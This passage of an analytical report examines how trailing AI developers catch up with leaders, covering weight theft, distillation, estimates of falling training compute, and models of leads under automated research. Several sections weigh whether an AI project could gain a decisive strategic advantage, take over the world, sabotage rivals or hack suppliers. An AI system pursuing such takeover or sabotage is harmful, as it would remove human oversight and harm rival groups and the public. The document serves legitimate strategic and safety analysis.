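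The agent therefore got most of the measured benefit of a training stage without repeating the developer's version of it. Chen and colleagues caution that they measured only the ten behaviours they set out to fix. Better behaviour is also different from greater ability, which a follower would care about more. In their main experiments, on small open models, they barred agents from training on a stronger model's outputs, a restriction a thief would not face.

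A follower that steals the weights can also distil the model more thoroughly than a customer can, because it can see the probability the model gives to every possible next word and train a new model on those probabilities. This would let it move the stolen model's abilities into a network of its own design without knowing the original recipe. Distillation still would not take the new network far beyond the old one. So the weights let a follower postpone rediscovery, and avoid some of it, as long as it is content to improve the leader's last model.

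### Taking a different path

A follower with the same output as the leader never closes the technique gap by rediscovering the leader's techniques, unless old techniques are easier to find than new ones. It might do better to look for a method the leader has missed.

Economists have reason to expect trailing firms to try harder. In Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 model, a leader that invents a better product partly replaces profits it already earns, while a challenger with the same invention takes the leader's business, so the challenger has more to gain from a large advance. Josh Lerner tested this on makers of computer disk drives in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997) and found that firms behind the leader innovated more. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites studies from 1995 and 2004 that also found catch-up behaviour among trailing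 firms.

I doubt that this carries over fully to automated AI research. Lerner found that the pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use, and a developer that keeps its best model for internal research is in a similar position. A better model also speeds up the leader's next round of research, which gives the leader a reason to keep innovating that disk-drive makers didn't have. A trailing firm's extra innovations may also be only rediscoveries of what the leader already found.

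Other theories predict that trailing firms also take bigger risks. According to *Penalizing Underdogs*, which draws on this work, laggards have less to lose and so favour disruptive technologies whose results vary widely. In the 24-unit example, suppose the follower can spend its eight months on an untried approach that has a 10% chance of yielding 60 units and otherwise yields nothing. The leader adds 24 units in the meantime. The follower ends 12 units ahead if the gamble succeeds and 48 behind if it fails. On average it ends 42 behind, whereas retracing the leader's steps would leave it 24 behind for certain.

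Whether the gamble makes sense depends on what the follower wants. A company that sells a cheaper model a few months after the leader is clearly better off retracing the leader's steps. A government that thinks only first place matters might prefer a 10% chance of it to no chance.

Society also has an interest in followers trying new approaches, because any that work add to what everyone could eventually know. But Bulut and Moschini (2005), in *Parallel Research, Multiple Intellectual Property Right Protection Instruments*, note that studies of patent races find competing firms choose research projects that are more alike than is best for society. An approach that has already worked for someone is less risky for each firm.

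A follower with secretive rivals also can't deliberately avoid the leader's path, because it can't see what that path is. If it runs the leader's old model, its copies will tend to follow that path anyway. DeepSeek's GRPO shows that a follower can develop its own techniques, but a useful new technique falls far short of a whole approach that overtakes the leader.

The follower can split its researchers among several paths. It should probably start with the leader's techniques that it has clues to, because retracing those takes little work. Without a clue, an old technique may take nearly as much work to find as a new one, so the follower loses little by sending some copies of its model in directions the model would not choose by itself.

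## How fast AI followers have caught up, and what compute allows

A follower can only take a path it has enough chips for. How many it needs depends partly on catch-up algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to match a level of ability that someone has already reached. If that requirement falls quickly, a follower with few chips can soon train a model as good as the leader's present one, provided it knows how.

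### The falling cost of an old level of ability

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) measured the fall for models released from 2023 to 2025. He took each model's ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks. He took its training compute, the number of operations in its training run, from Epoch AI's database.

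For each level of ability, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through them. Suppose the first model to score 40 took 100 units of compute, one released six months later took 30, and one released six months after that took 6. The line would show a 17-fold fall in a year. These are his results for the nine levels he relied on most:

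| Score reached | Models that set a record | Period | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26-fold |
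| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |

The median fall was 16-fold a year, including three higher levels with only two record-setting models each. A weighted average on a logarithmic scale gave 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. Without the score of 45, that average would be about 25-fold. Taking other evidence into account, Scher guessed 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between 2 and 200.

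The result for a score of 45 shows how the method can go wrong. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model in the data to reach that score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. Grok 3 had used far more compute than the score required, since, as Scher points out, nobody had made training ten times more efficient in a week.

Scher also compared two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, performed better and took about 7.8 × 10²³ operations. That is an 11-fold fall in training compute, equivalent to about 47-fold per year.

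These rates imply a delay for a follower with fewer chips. If it trains with a tenth of the leader's compute, it has to wait until the requirement has fallen tenfold:

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Delay with a fifth of the leader's compute | Delay with a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 18 months | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 8 months | 12 months |
| 20-fold | 6 months | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 7 months |

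The table assumes that the follower always has the most efficient methods anyone has found. Scher's lines run through the most efficient models regardless of who made them. One of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came from a leading developer, and most of the others came from developers who could read one another's papers and train on one another's outputs. A follower that had to rediscover the methods on its own would wait longer.

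### Objections to the estimate

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised several objections in a public exchange with Scher. He first argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so that catching up with them would be easier than catching up with the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When Scher reran the analysis without either model, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, although he still thought this was a large change for two data points.

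Shah also thought the results were too scattered for the method to be reliable. Depending on which models Scher included, the yearly fall for a single level could range from 1.2-fold to more than a quadrillion-fold. Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in a particular number, but even most of the lower results were above 3-fold, his estimate before the analysis.

Shah also had doubts about the scores. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so a newer model may score higher without being more capable. Scher accepted both points as limitations.

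They disagreed more about reasoning models such as o1, which move some of the cost from training to use. Scher counted this as a technique like any other and thought running costs were usually too small to matter, while Shah thought they mattered for useful work. I think Shah's view fits this case better, because a follower that wants thousands of automated researchers pays the running cost for every copy.

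By the end, the two were fairly close. Shah agreed that 3 was too low and expected a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year.

The figure of 3 comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of 231 models that covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its data ended in 2023, before reasoning models. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale and estimated a sixfold fall per year. They also tried a method much like Scher's, which gave about 10, but considered it too unreliable for their main result. Scher replied that their main result relied on just 12 models from three generations of Llama.

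Anson Ho, who worked on both studies, later reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI. His best guess was that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He is wary of fitting trends to so few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 244 million in a year.

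Ho also suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, including data that stronger models generate. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. A follower with no access to a stronger model would therefore catch up more slowly than these estimates imply. A follower that had stolen the leader's weights could use the leader's model as a very good teacher.

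### A forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 after a training run of about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher predicted that within a year, some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth as many. His 80% range was 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Shah forecast 3 × 10²³, with a range of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

The date has passed, but few developers disclose enough to estimate a model's training compute, so any check is indirect. In February 2026, Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, which uses about 3 billion of its weights at a time. It scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of many benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is about as good as V3.2-Exp, scored 146.5, a difference well within the margin of error.

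If Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5 Flash on as much text as it used for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which also uses about 3 billion weights at a time, the run took about 6.5 × 10²³ operations, about a sixth of the figure for V3.2-Exp. With twice as much text, the share would be about a third.

So the requirement had probably fallen three- to sixfold in five months, or roughly 14- to 76-fold a year. At the older estimate of threefold a year, it would have fallen only 1.6-fold. The faster fall fits Scher's forecast and is some evidence against the older estimate, but it depends on one model and a guess about its training data.

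### How many months behind followers are

Epoch AI also measures how far behind followers are in time. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and finds how long ago the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

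The corresponding figure for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is four months. Epoch AI calculated it for January 1 to May 28, 2026, with a more lenient test. The test counted an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. Requiring the open model to score higher would raise the average lag to six months.

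Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so these figures describe much the same group of followers. Epoch AI's earlier figure for open models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the four-month figure may mean that open models have slipped back slightly. It doesn't mean that the lag has almost halved since 2023.

Those measurements predate the test results for Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model. After a day on the narrow research task that Prime Intellect set in August, Kimi K3 placed between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, but well behind Fable 5.

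Epoch AI's figures may understate the lag. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic had three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

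### What a steady lag means

A lag of this kind is the age of the leader's last model that was no better than the follower's. The follower may take more or less time than that to reach the leader's current level. For example, if the leader got there by using ten times as many chips, a follower that cannot buy those chips has to wait for better techniques.

The scores that Epoch AI lists for late 2025 and early 2026 show a follower keeping pace without gaining:

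| | December 2025 | April 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 154.2 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 159.4 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 5.2 |
| Best open-weight model | 146.5 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 151.6 (Kimi K2.6) | 5.1 |
| Gap | 7.7 | 7.8 | |

The open developers gained about 1.1 points a month. At that rate, they would need seven months to reach GPT-5.5 Pro's score. By then, closed developers advancing at the same speed would have gained another eight points. If the open developers became 25% faster and the closed ones did not, the gap would take more than two years to close.

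Keeping pace has become harder. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. A follower that stayed seven months behind would have had to almost double its own speed, and its gap in points would also have almost doubled. So the record shows that followers can speed up as much as the leader, at least when techniques spread and both sides are getting more chips, but it does not show them going faster than the leader for long. Followers could fall further behind if automated research speeds up the leader more than it speeds them up.

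### What experiments and training runs require

AI developers use their chips to test ideas, train final models and serve customers. Most of their compute goes to experiments, according to Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, written for Epoch AI. Even followers such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, although they can learn from what others have published.

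*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into developing 36 pre-training techniques used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For the techniques that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled every year.

That trend favours a follower. If a technique that the leader found a year ago took half as much compute to develop as a new one takes today, a follower with half the leader's chips could reproduce the leader's past techniques as fast as the leader develops new ones, but a follower with a tenth of the chips could not. Barnett also concluded that caps on compute alone would probably not slow innovation much, which suggests that a developer with few chips could still develop many techniques.

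Even a follower that knows every detail of a pre-training technique usually needs a new training run to use it, and a mistake can ruin the whole run. Followers can add some post-training techniques to an existing model with much less compute.

### Techniques that need scale

Some techniques are worth more to a developer with more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with varying amounts of compute, using either the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, or the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

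Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to the compute that developers used in 2023 and estimated that training had become 3,360 times more efficient than with LSTMs. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from switching to transformers and correcting how developers divide compute between model size and training text. The other improvements they tested, such as better optimisers, raised efficiency less than tenfold in total and helped about as much at every scale of compute.

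A technique like the transformer can increase the leader's advantage even if the follower copies it perfectly. In Ho's summary of the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as compute rose 30-fold. If that trend continues, a tenfold compute gap between two developers using transformers is worth at least as much as a 25-fold gap was when both used LSTMs.

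The trend may not continue. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to about 10²³ operations from runs that used at most about 10¹⁸. They did not measure post-training improvements, and they left the gains from better data out of their total. Ho points out that models improved a lot in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and better data probably explains this more easily than scale does.

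Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect on measured progress is small over short periods. In his invented example, a company trains with three times as much compute as a year earlier and measures a roughly threefold gain from its new techniques. At the previous year's scale, the same techniques might still give a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson was asking about a company whose compute stays constant, but a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would lose more because the difference in scale is larger.

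Scale also affects what a follower can learn from experiments. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many techniques that look good in small tests and fail in large ones. DeepSeek saw the opposite with R1, when its method failed on small models and succeeded on a large one. A follower that can only run small experiments will more often adopt methods that fail at scale and reject methods that would work. It will also find it harder to tell which rumours about the leader's methods are true.

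### Three routes for a developer with a tenth of the compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho's essay considers three ways a smaller developer could make up such a difference, and counts each only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one.

The first is to invent techniques faster than the leader. A shortage of chips pushes developers to be efficient, and they risk less by trying an untested method when their training runs are small. DeepSeek's researchers have produced well-known techniques this way. But the richer companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho thinks the larger developer will probably innovate faster, and notes that OpenAI and Google produced the first reasoning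 models, the main scaling laws and modern transformer-based language models.

The second is to reproduce the leader's techniques, as followers did with AlphaFold 2 and o1. Ho accepts that this helps, but not enough to make up for a tenfold gap. The leader can also copy followers, easily so when they publish their methods and weights, and researchers move between leaders and followers in both directions. The smaller developer still pays for its own experiments, and each training run takes months, during which the leader keeps advancing.

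I think the first part of that argument is weaker than the rest. A follower has more to copy, since the leader by definition has techniques it lacks. A leader that keeps its methods secret while its followers publish could reverse this, but the follower would then have to reconstruct or rediscover those methods, which takes more compute than copying.

The third is distillation, or training on the outputs of the leader's models. Ho considers this the most promising route because it clearly helps the developer with the weaker model more, though he expects a several-fold saving, short of tenfold. One of his examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

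Ho concludes that a developer probably can't fully make up for a tenfold gap in compute, although he does not rule it out if someone makes a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. He attributes the steady Chinese lag to a roughly steady gap in compute. He expects the lag to persist or grow over the next two or three years, because export controls limit China's supply of chips while American companies are building very large data centres.

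If Ho is right, a follower's position depends more on its chips than on how cleverly it catches up. But he was writing about developers where humans still directed most of the research. Stealing a much better model would give a follower research labour that none of his three routes provides, though the follower would need chips to run the model.

### A thief with a fifth of the compute

One contributor to an online discussion of model theft imagined a leader with a model that can automate 90% of AI research. With its chips, the leader can use that model to train a much better one in four months, then use the second to train a roughly superintelligent one in another four. A rival steals the first model but has only a fifth of the compute, so each step takes it 20 months.

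The leader finishes both steps in eight months, and the rival with the stolen model finishes in 40. The theft saves the rival the roughly 18 months it would have needed to build an equally good model, but the rival still finishes 32 months after the leader.

A model of research speed makes it possible to check the assumption that a fifth of the compute means a fifth of the speed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

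software progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The thief's researchers are copies of the stolen model, so they need chips too. With a fifth of the leader's copies and a fifth of its compute for experiments, the formula gives exactly a fifth of the leader's speed, or 20 months a step. If the thief had as much research labour as the leader and a fifth of the compute for experiments, it would go at 48% of the leader's speed and take about eight months a step. Human researchers would bring the thief closer to eight months, but they matter less as AI systems take over more of the work.

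The example leaves out catch-up progress. Suppose the leader finishes its second model in month four and the compute needed to match that model then falls 20-fold a year. It would fall fivefold in just over six months, so the thief could have an equivalent model by about month ten instead of month 20. That would happen only if the leader's new techniques spread or the thief could easily reconstruct them. If the leader keeps both the model and the methods to itself, month 20 is more realistic.

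The contributor worried most that the leader would not know how fast the thief could work. The leader could not rule out that the thief would succeed in as little as five months, whereas it could have counted on at least 17 months if it had kept the weights safe. It might therefore rush and spend less time on safety because of a rival that was actually years behind.

### Anthropic's figures on training compute

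In December 2026, Anthropic gave reasons to think compute matters less than Ho's analysis implies. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he has seen data that outsiders can only estimate. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

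A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, running at 40% of their maximum speed. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Most of the year's Claude models therefore took at most about 17 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, and some probably took much less. At Scher's rate of 20-fold a year, a 17-fold difference would disappear in about 11 months.

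Some readers concluded that trailing developers were closer to dangerous capabilities than they had thought. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) argued that Kaplan's figures were bad news for any international agreement that relied on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones, and guessed that Fable 5 had taken about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If newer techniques had since cut that to a third, a follower using them would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it.

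Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits his view of algorithmic progress, because developers use compute to find better algorithms. The leader's earlier spending on experiments can make a final training run fairly cheap.

Suppose a leader spends 90 units of compute a year on experiments and 10 on its final model, and a follower has 20 units a year in total. If the follower has stolen all the techniques, it can train an equivalent model with half its yearly budget. Suppose instead that it has to rediscover them, and that this takes 65% of the original effort, the average for imitation in Mansfield's study. It would then need 58.5 units for experiments and 10 for the final run, which would take almost three and a half years at 20 units a year.

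## Catch-up when both sides automate their research

In most of the examples so far, the leader's research ran at a steady pace. In a research loop the leader's pace keeps rising, and a follower that automates its own research may accelerate in the same way some months later. Whether that counts as catching up depends on how one measures the gap and how many techniques the follower still gets from outside.

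### Two cars on a ramp

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, got this wrong at first and then explained his mistake. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagined a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many AI projects improving gradually. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that it could take over the world if it chose to. Others thought its rivals would always be too close behind.

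He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage as 30 years did.

Kokotajlo thought a project could hold such a lead because leaks and spying would not speed up along with research. They would still depend on people working in the same kinds of companies and governments. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States. He also expected investors to support a leading project for years before it had to sell anything that others could copy.

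In Daniel Kokotajlo's model, each project can use its own secret innovations and everyone's public ones. The project with the most secrets progresses fastest, so its lead over the next project grows. He later wrote in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

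He compared two projects that share nothing to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. In this report's terms, the technique gap widens while the time lag stays the same. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time between the cars shrinks a lot.

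Some invented numbers show how much sharing matters. The leader gains 100 techniques a year and the follower is a year behind, so it lacks 100. Automation then raises the leader's pace to 1,000 a year. Both sides get the shared techniques immediately. The follower finds the rest for itself, at the pace the leader had a year earlier. Once both have reached full speed, the gap is as follows:

| Share of new techniques that both sides get | Technique gap | Time lag |
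|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 12 months |
| Half | 550 | 6.6 months |
| 90% | 190 | 2.3 months |

The technique gap grows in every row, so Kokotajlo's original conclusion could still hold if power depends on techniques and not on time. When a commenter on the review suggested this, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". But his benchmark was a lead worth 30 years of ordinary progress, or 3,000 techniques in this example. With a thirtyfold speed-up and no sharing, a one-year lag would produce a gap that large. With the same speed-up and 90% sharing, the gap would be only 390 techniques.

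### A six-month lag during explosive growth

The cars eventually reach a constant speed, but a research loop might keep accelerating. A simple equation for explosive growth is:

A(t) = 1/(T − t)

Here A is the level of technology and T is the date at which the formula makes A infinite. In Nelson and Phelps's equation, T stood for the best available knowledge. Each doubling of A takes half as long as the one before, so A rises from 1 to 2 in six months and from 2 to 4 in the next three.

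A follower on the same path six months later has a level of 1/(T − t + 0.5), with time in years. The time lag never changes, but the leader's relative advantage does:

| Time before T | Leader's level | Follower's level | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 0.1 years (about five weeks) | 10 | 1.7 | 6 times |
| 0.01 years (about four days) | 100 | 2.0 | 51 times |

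If both sides doubled their level every six months and the follower stayed six months behind, the leader would always be twice as far along. A constant time lag gives the leader a constant relative advantage under steady exponential growth and a rapidly growing one under explosive growth.

Real technology can't improve without limit. If progress stops at a level of 100, the follower gets there six months after the leader, and it climbs from about 11 to 100 in the last month. So a follower can look hopelessly behind for five months and then catch up in a few weeks, unless the leader has used the time to stop it from competing.

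### Whether copying speeds up too

In August 2025 Tom Davidson asked a similar question about whole economies, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a big trading bloc grows faster than a small one. With 25% of world output, the United States could not outgrow the other 75% if everyone got the new AI at the same time and the other countries traded with one another. Its best chance would be to keep a technological lead, but Davidson thought preventing technology from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort.

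Kokotajlo disagreed in a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong. He repeated his point that people leak, spy and take products apart at a human pace. If one country were making progress 100 times faster than normal, its rivals would still need about as long as before to work out how its new products were made.

Davidson replied that if AI makes inventing 100 times faster, it should make copying at least 100 times faster, because a copier starts with extra clues, such as the product itself or a public demonstration. New products would also travel and sell faster. He doubted that spies and hackers contributed much to the spread of AI techniques, and thought that OpenAI had probably contributed more by selling o1 and publishing about it.

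Davidson had assumed that the follower's AI would be about as capable as the leader's, while Kokotajlo had imagined a leader with superintelligent AI and a follower relying on people. Kokotajlo agreed that technology might spread almost 100 times faster if other countries had their own superintelligent workforce. But he thought a follower would more realistically have weaker AI, because it would be at an earlier stage of its own research loop.

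Suppose a product takes a year to copy at human speed, and the leader's research runs at 100 times human speed. The table gives the outcome for three followers.

| Follower's copying speed | Time to copy | Leader's progress meanwhile, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times human speed | 4 days | 1 |
| 10 times human speed | 5 weeks | 10 |
| Human speed | 1 year | 100 |

The follower with weaker AI copies the product in five weeks, much faster than anyone could today, but by then the leader has made another ten years' worth of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo likewise argued that whatever the follower has finished copying is probably already obsolete. He estimated from *AI 2027* that when the leader's algorithmic progress is 100 times faster than normal, a project six months behind does not yet have AI that matches the best human researchers.

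Davidson then conceded that a follower might be too slow to catch up by copying if progress accelerated as it does in *AI 2027*. He estimated that a six-month lag would in that case be worth about six orders of magnitude of effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the techniques). The leader's advantage might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times faster and are much smarter.

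That concession depends on the assumed acceleration. At Scher's rate of 20-fold a year, the compute needed to match an old model falls only about 4.5-fold in six months, whereas Davidson estimates a millionfold difference. A millionfold fall in six months would require progress, measured in orders of magnitude, to be about nine times as fast as Scher's rate.

Several disagreements remained:

- **How far AI software can improve before it levels off.** Davidson expects followers to reach roughly equal AI once the leader's progress fizzles out. Kokotajlo thinks the leader will have gone too far in other ways by then.
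- **How quickly the leader can turn better AI into factories and robots.** If this takes years, a follower six months behind has time to recover. Kokotajlo thinks a leader might control more than half of the economy that matters within those six months.
- **How long the leader is the only one with such AI.** It might sabotage its rivals, which Davidson called Kokotajlo's best argument.
- **Whether other companies can demand a share of the gains.** ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, could wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could buy or hack ASML, or hire its suppliers. Davidson thinks that replacing it would take many months.

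The first disagreement matters most for a developer trying to catch up in AI research. If there is a ceiling that both sides can reach, a fixed lag of six months is temporary. The other three disagreements are about what the leader could do before the follower reaches it.

### A model with feedback in both directions

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, formally models when an early lead shrinks and when it grows. The model has a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc, and tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI technology, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have for running it. Some versions add a fourth gap, in other capital. Together these gaps produce a gap in income.

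All the gaps are logarithms, so a gap of zero means the two sides are level and a gap of about 0.7 means the leader has twice as much. Leaving out the leader's temporary head start and any shortage of hardware, the main equations are:

- yearly change in technology gap = p × technology gap + q × deployment gap
- yearly change in deployment gap = r × technology gap + s × deployment gap

The number p depends on how fast knowledge spreads to the follower and how much the leader's better AI helps the leader pull away. If the first effect is stronger, p is negative and the technology gap shrinks. At p = −0.14, for instance, the gap halves in about five years. If the second is stronger, p is positive and an existing gap causes further widening. The number q is how much the leader learns from using its AI widely, and r is the extent to which better technology helps the leader deploy more. Sytsma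 always sets s to be negative, so a deployment gap shrinks if nothing sustains it.

When p and s are both negative, the two sides converge only if p × s is greater than q × r. If p and s are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. The gaps then close if q and r are both 0.1, since their product is 0.01, but grow without limit if q and r are both 0.3, since their product is 0.09. This happens even though each gap would shrink on its own. The leader can therefore pull away while technology spreads steadily to the follower, because it learns from deployment faster than its knowledge spreads.

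When chips are scarce, the leader can deploy only as much AI as its hardware allows, which slows it down at first. But its higher income pays for more hardware, which allows more deployment and more learning. If this happens fast enough, the shortage protects the leader, since the follower cannot afford as much hardware.

Sytsma calls it a decisive economic advantage when such feedback overwhelms the forces of catch-up. To see how often this happens, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing most parameter values at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start ranged from three months to two years. Capital either moved quickly to wherever it was most productive or built up slowly through saving.

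| Head start | Capital | Gaps converge | Gaps grow, but income gap stays under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the two sides converged, which depended on the feedback. The income gap reached 100-fold in 2,024 runs. Of these, 1,942 had a positive p, 80 reached that gap through reinvestment in hardware, and two reached it through the loop between deployment and learning.

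These percentages largely result from the choice of ranges, and Sytsma emphasises that they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew p evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of runs had a positive p, and in this model a positive p always leads to divergence. Among the runs with a negative p, more than half converged and only about one in 18 reached a 100-fold gap. The simulations are therefore of little use for predicting whether a leader in AI will pull away without knowing the sign of p.

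The upper limit of 0.50 comes from Eth and Davidson's work on software progress. Sytsma assumed that automation speeds up the leader's software progress fourfold, that half of this progress matters for technology quality, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after knowledge spreads to the follower. The calculation assumes that only the leader automates its research. If the follower automates too, the leader's extra speed is smaller, and p could easily be negative.

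Sytsma's use of the result also has a problem. The calculation gives the speed at which the leader pulls away, about 0.5 a year on the logarithmic scale, but the model multiplies 0.5 by the current gap on that scale to get the speed. The two speeds match only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. For larger gaps, the model makes the leader pull away faster than the calculation supports.

### Comparison with the catch-up equations

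When p is negative, Sytsma's model falls between the two forms of catch-up that Benhabib and Spiegel compared. The table gives the yearly growth that absorption adds for the follower in each model, with the rate of absorption set at 0.5.

| Leader's level relative to follower's | Open-ended form | Sytsma's form | Capped form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 4 times | 1.50 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
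| 10 times | 4.50 | 1.15 | 0.45 |
| 100 times | 49.50 | 2.30 | 0.50 |

In the earlier example, the leader's own growth was 1.0 a year and the follower's was 0.4. The follower settled at 45% of the leader's level with the open-ended form and kept falling further behind with the capped one. With Sytsma's form and no feedback from deployment, it would settle at 30%.

Sytsma notes that if catch-up became stronger as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at a very large gap. A cap on absorption would have the opposite effect. A follower might then be able to recover from a small gap but not a large one, so the size of the leader's initial head start could decide the outcome.

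Sytsma's model suits a research loop better than the catch-up equations do, because it allows a lead to make the leader faster, while the equations give the leader a constant growth rate. But it keeps all its rates fixed over the 20 years, including the rate at which knowledge spreads. It therefore cannot resolve Davidson and Kokotajlo's disagreement about whether copying would speed up along with invention.

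### What would keep techniques from spreading

Secrecy reduces the share of techniques that both sides get, and in the car example it preserves the time lag. In 2019 Kokotajlo expected the leading AI companies to "go quiet" at some point, using public research while keeping their own secret. He thought a single company could manage this better than a country. England tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. An entire economy has many more places to leak from than one AI project.

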